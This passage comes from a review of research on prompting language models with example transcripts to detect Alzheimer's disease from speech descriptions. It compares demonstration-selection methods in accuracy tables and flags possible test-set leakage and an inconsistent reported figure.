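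For those 105, a search for the most similar transcript could return the query itself with the correct label, unless the software excludes it. In the worst case, the model got all 105 right by copying, and its accuracy on the other 444 was 70.2 percent with the four criteria and 62.5 percent with similar demonstrations, instead of 75.9 and 69.7. Random selection would rarely pick the query, so its accuracy would stay close to 66.5 percent, and similar demonstrations would do worse than random ones. The overlap does not obviously favour the four criteria over similarity retrieval, since both can find the copy, but it makes every comparison with random demonstrations on Pitt hard to trust. ADReSS and Lu do not have this problem.

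### Selecting demonstrations by measured gain

Li and colleagues chose demonstrations by how much they had helped on other transcripts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct every training transcript j, first alone and then after each possible demonstration i, and recorded

> gain(i, j) = P(correct label of j | i and j) − P(correct label of j | j alone)

With 108 transcripts, this takes 11,556 prompts with one demonstration each, and Li and colleagues average the results over three runs. For a new query, they find the 13 most similar training transcripts and choose the demonstrations with the highest average gain on those 13. The chosen demonstrations need not resemble the query, because similarity is used only to select the 13 transcripts.

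The table gives results on the ADReSS test set with four demonstrations, two from each class. AUC is the probability, in percent, that the model scores a random patient as more likely to be ill than a random control. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the threshold that separates the two answers.

| Selection | Accuracy | Patients recognised | Controls recognised | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
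| No demonstrations | 57.6 | 100.0 | 15.3 | 57.6 |
| Random | 75.7 | 93.1 | 58.3 | 81.5 |
| Most similar | 70.1 | 91.7 | 48.6 | 80.0 |
| Measured gain | 80.5 | 70.8 | 86.1 | 85.8 |

Without demonstrations, the model classified every patient and most controls as having Alzheimer's disease. Much of the early rise in accuracy came from correcting this bias. The increase in AUC shows that the demonstrations also helped the model tell the two groups apart.

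Selecting by measured gain improved both accuracy and AUC, although it missed more patients. The accuracy listed for it in the table may be slightly too high. The two classes are equally large, so accuracy should be the average of the two middle columns, as it is in the other rows, but that average is 78.5 for measured gain.

Li and colleagues found the same ranking on Canary, a separate set of 130 people with longer descriptions. Measured gain reached 78.5 percent there, and random demonstrations reached 73.1 percent. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, measured gain reached 67.7 percent on ADReSS, barely above the 66.8 percent the model reached without demonstrations.

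The instructions mattered about as much as the demonstrations. The full prompt explained the picture task and told the model to consider vocabulary, sentence structure, missing details, coherence and repetition. With a bare prompt, the score for demonstrations chosen by measured gain fell from 80.5 to 69.8 percent on ADReSS, no better than random demonstrations, and from 78.5 to 63.1 percent on Canary. With the full prompt and no demonstrations, the model scored 73.3 percent on Canary. It evidently had some knowledge of how dementia affects language, more than the zero-shot results of Su and colleagues suggest.

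### Longer prompts

Li and colleagues also tried up to 80 demonstrations, which gives much better evidence of saturation than four pairs. On the ADReSS training set, they used cross-validation, testing on each part in turn with demonstrations from the rest.

| Test set | Selection | 4 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSS, training | Random | 68.4 | 73.7 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| ADReSS, training | Measured gain | 79.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
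| ADReSS, test | Random | 75.7 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| ADReSS, test | Measured gain | 80.5 | 75.5 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| Canary | Random | 73.1 | 72.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Canary | Measured gain | 78.5 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 70.8 |

With random demonstrations, accuracy on the ADReSS training set rose with up to 50 of them, but accuracy on the other two sets never exceeded its four-shot level. The two selection methods reach similar accuracy at 80 demonstrations because the prompt then contains most of the available transcripts with either method.

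The decline is harder to explain by redundancy when demonstrations are ranked by measured gain. If the later demonstrations only repeated the first four, accuracy should have stayed near 80 percent, but it fell by about eight points on both the ADReSS test set and Canary. Either the model could no longer make good use of the best demonstrations, or the later ones misled it. The second explanation is plausible because the method adds demonstrations in order of usefulness, so the last ones may have had a negative gain. Replacing the later demonstrations with filler of the same length would help to separate these possibilities.

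Other methods scored higher with similar data. Trained on the ADReSS training set, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) using hand-designed language features scored 79.9 percent on the test set, and the small language model BERT scored 79.3. Llama reached 77.1 percent after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with about 72 percent when it had 80 of the same transcripts in its prompt. This suggests that the prompt contained information the model did not use, though a five-point difference on 48 people is only two or three people. On Canary, fine-tuned Llama scored only 63.8 percent, below every result in the table, so training was not always the better way to use a small number of examples.

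### Adding a trained model's judgement

Su, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Knowledge-Guided In-Context Learning for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease*, reached higher accuracy by adding information that plain demonstrations lack. Their method, EK-ICL, includes a confidence score from a small language model trained for the task and a score that summarises the speaker's use of six categories, such as actions, locations and fillers like "uh". It also renames the labels "Good" and "Bad". The large model answers three times, each time with one demonstration whose structure resembles the query's, and EK-ICL uses the majority answer.

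| Method | ADReSS | Lu | Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-ICL | 93.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| EK-ICL without the confidence score | 50.0 | 38.1 | 44.3 |
| SPZ, a small fine-tuned model | 91.7 | 83.3 | 78.0 |

Without the confidence score, the large model labelled almost everyone healthy, and on Lu it recognised one of the 27 patients. With the score, EK-ICL classified only one more person correctly on ADReSS and two more on Lu than SPZ, an earlier small model for the same task. The results mainly show that a large model can follow a trained classifier's output, and they give little evidence of what it can learn from demonstrations.

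Su, Miao and colleagues also tried 30 pairs of label words. "Good" and "Bad" worked best, while more natural pairs such as "AD" and "Non-AD" gave unstable results or failed. They compared the pairs on the ADReSS test set, so if they used the results to choose their labels, the 93.8 percent figure is somewhat inflated.

The baselines in this study show how much accuracy depends on the prompt. With three similar demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 37.5 percent on the ADReSS test set. In the study of the four retrieval criteria, which has several of the same authors, the same model scored 71 percent on the same people with three similar pairs. This gap is several times larger than any gain from diversity or contrast in this section. The two prompts differ in the number of demonstrations, the instructions and probably the labels.

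### What models already represent

A model can fail at this task even though its hidden states distinguish patients from controls. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (Wang, Rezaii and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received the recordings and transcripts of the ADReSS descriptions. When asked directly for a diagnosis, it was right 52.1 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues then trained a small classifier on its hidden states without changing the model, and this classifier was right 87.5 percent of the time.

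The model's general pre-training had already given it features that separate the two groups, but it lacked the link from those features to the diagnosis. The demonstrations may only need to show which familiar features matter, as with the private messages in Kossen and colleagues' test. The result also fits Gao and Gao's finding that models failed to learn rules from a prompt when a simple classifier could not identify the classes from their hidden states. Here a classifier can identify them, so better demonstrations might help. But the recordings contain pauses and tone of voice, and a model that reads only transcripts may represent the difference between the groups less clearly.

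Newer commercial models also do poorly without demonstrations. Liu and colleagues tested two on 109 Pitt recordings, 62 of them from patients. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 63.1 percent of the time and GPT-audio-1.5 66.4 percent, while calling everyone a patient would have scored 56.9 percent. Their own seven-billion-parameter model, trained on real and synthetic descriptions, reached 81.1 percent. They gave the commercial models no demonstrations, so it is still unclear whether a stronger model's accuracy would level off after more demonstrations, or at a higher level.
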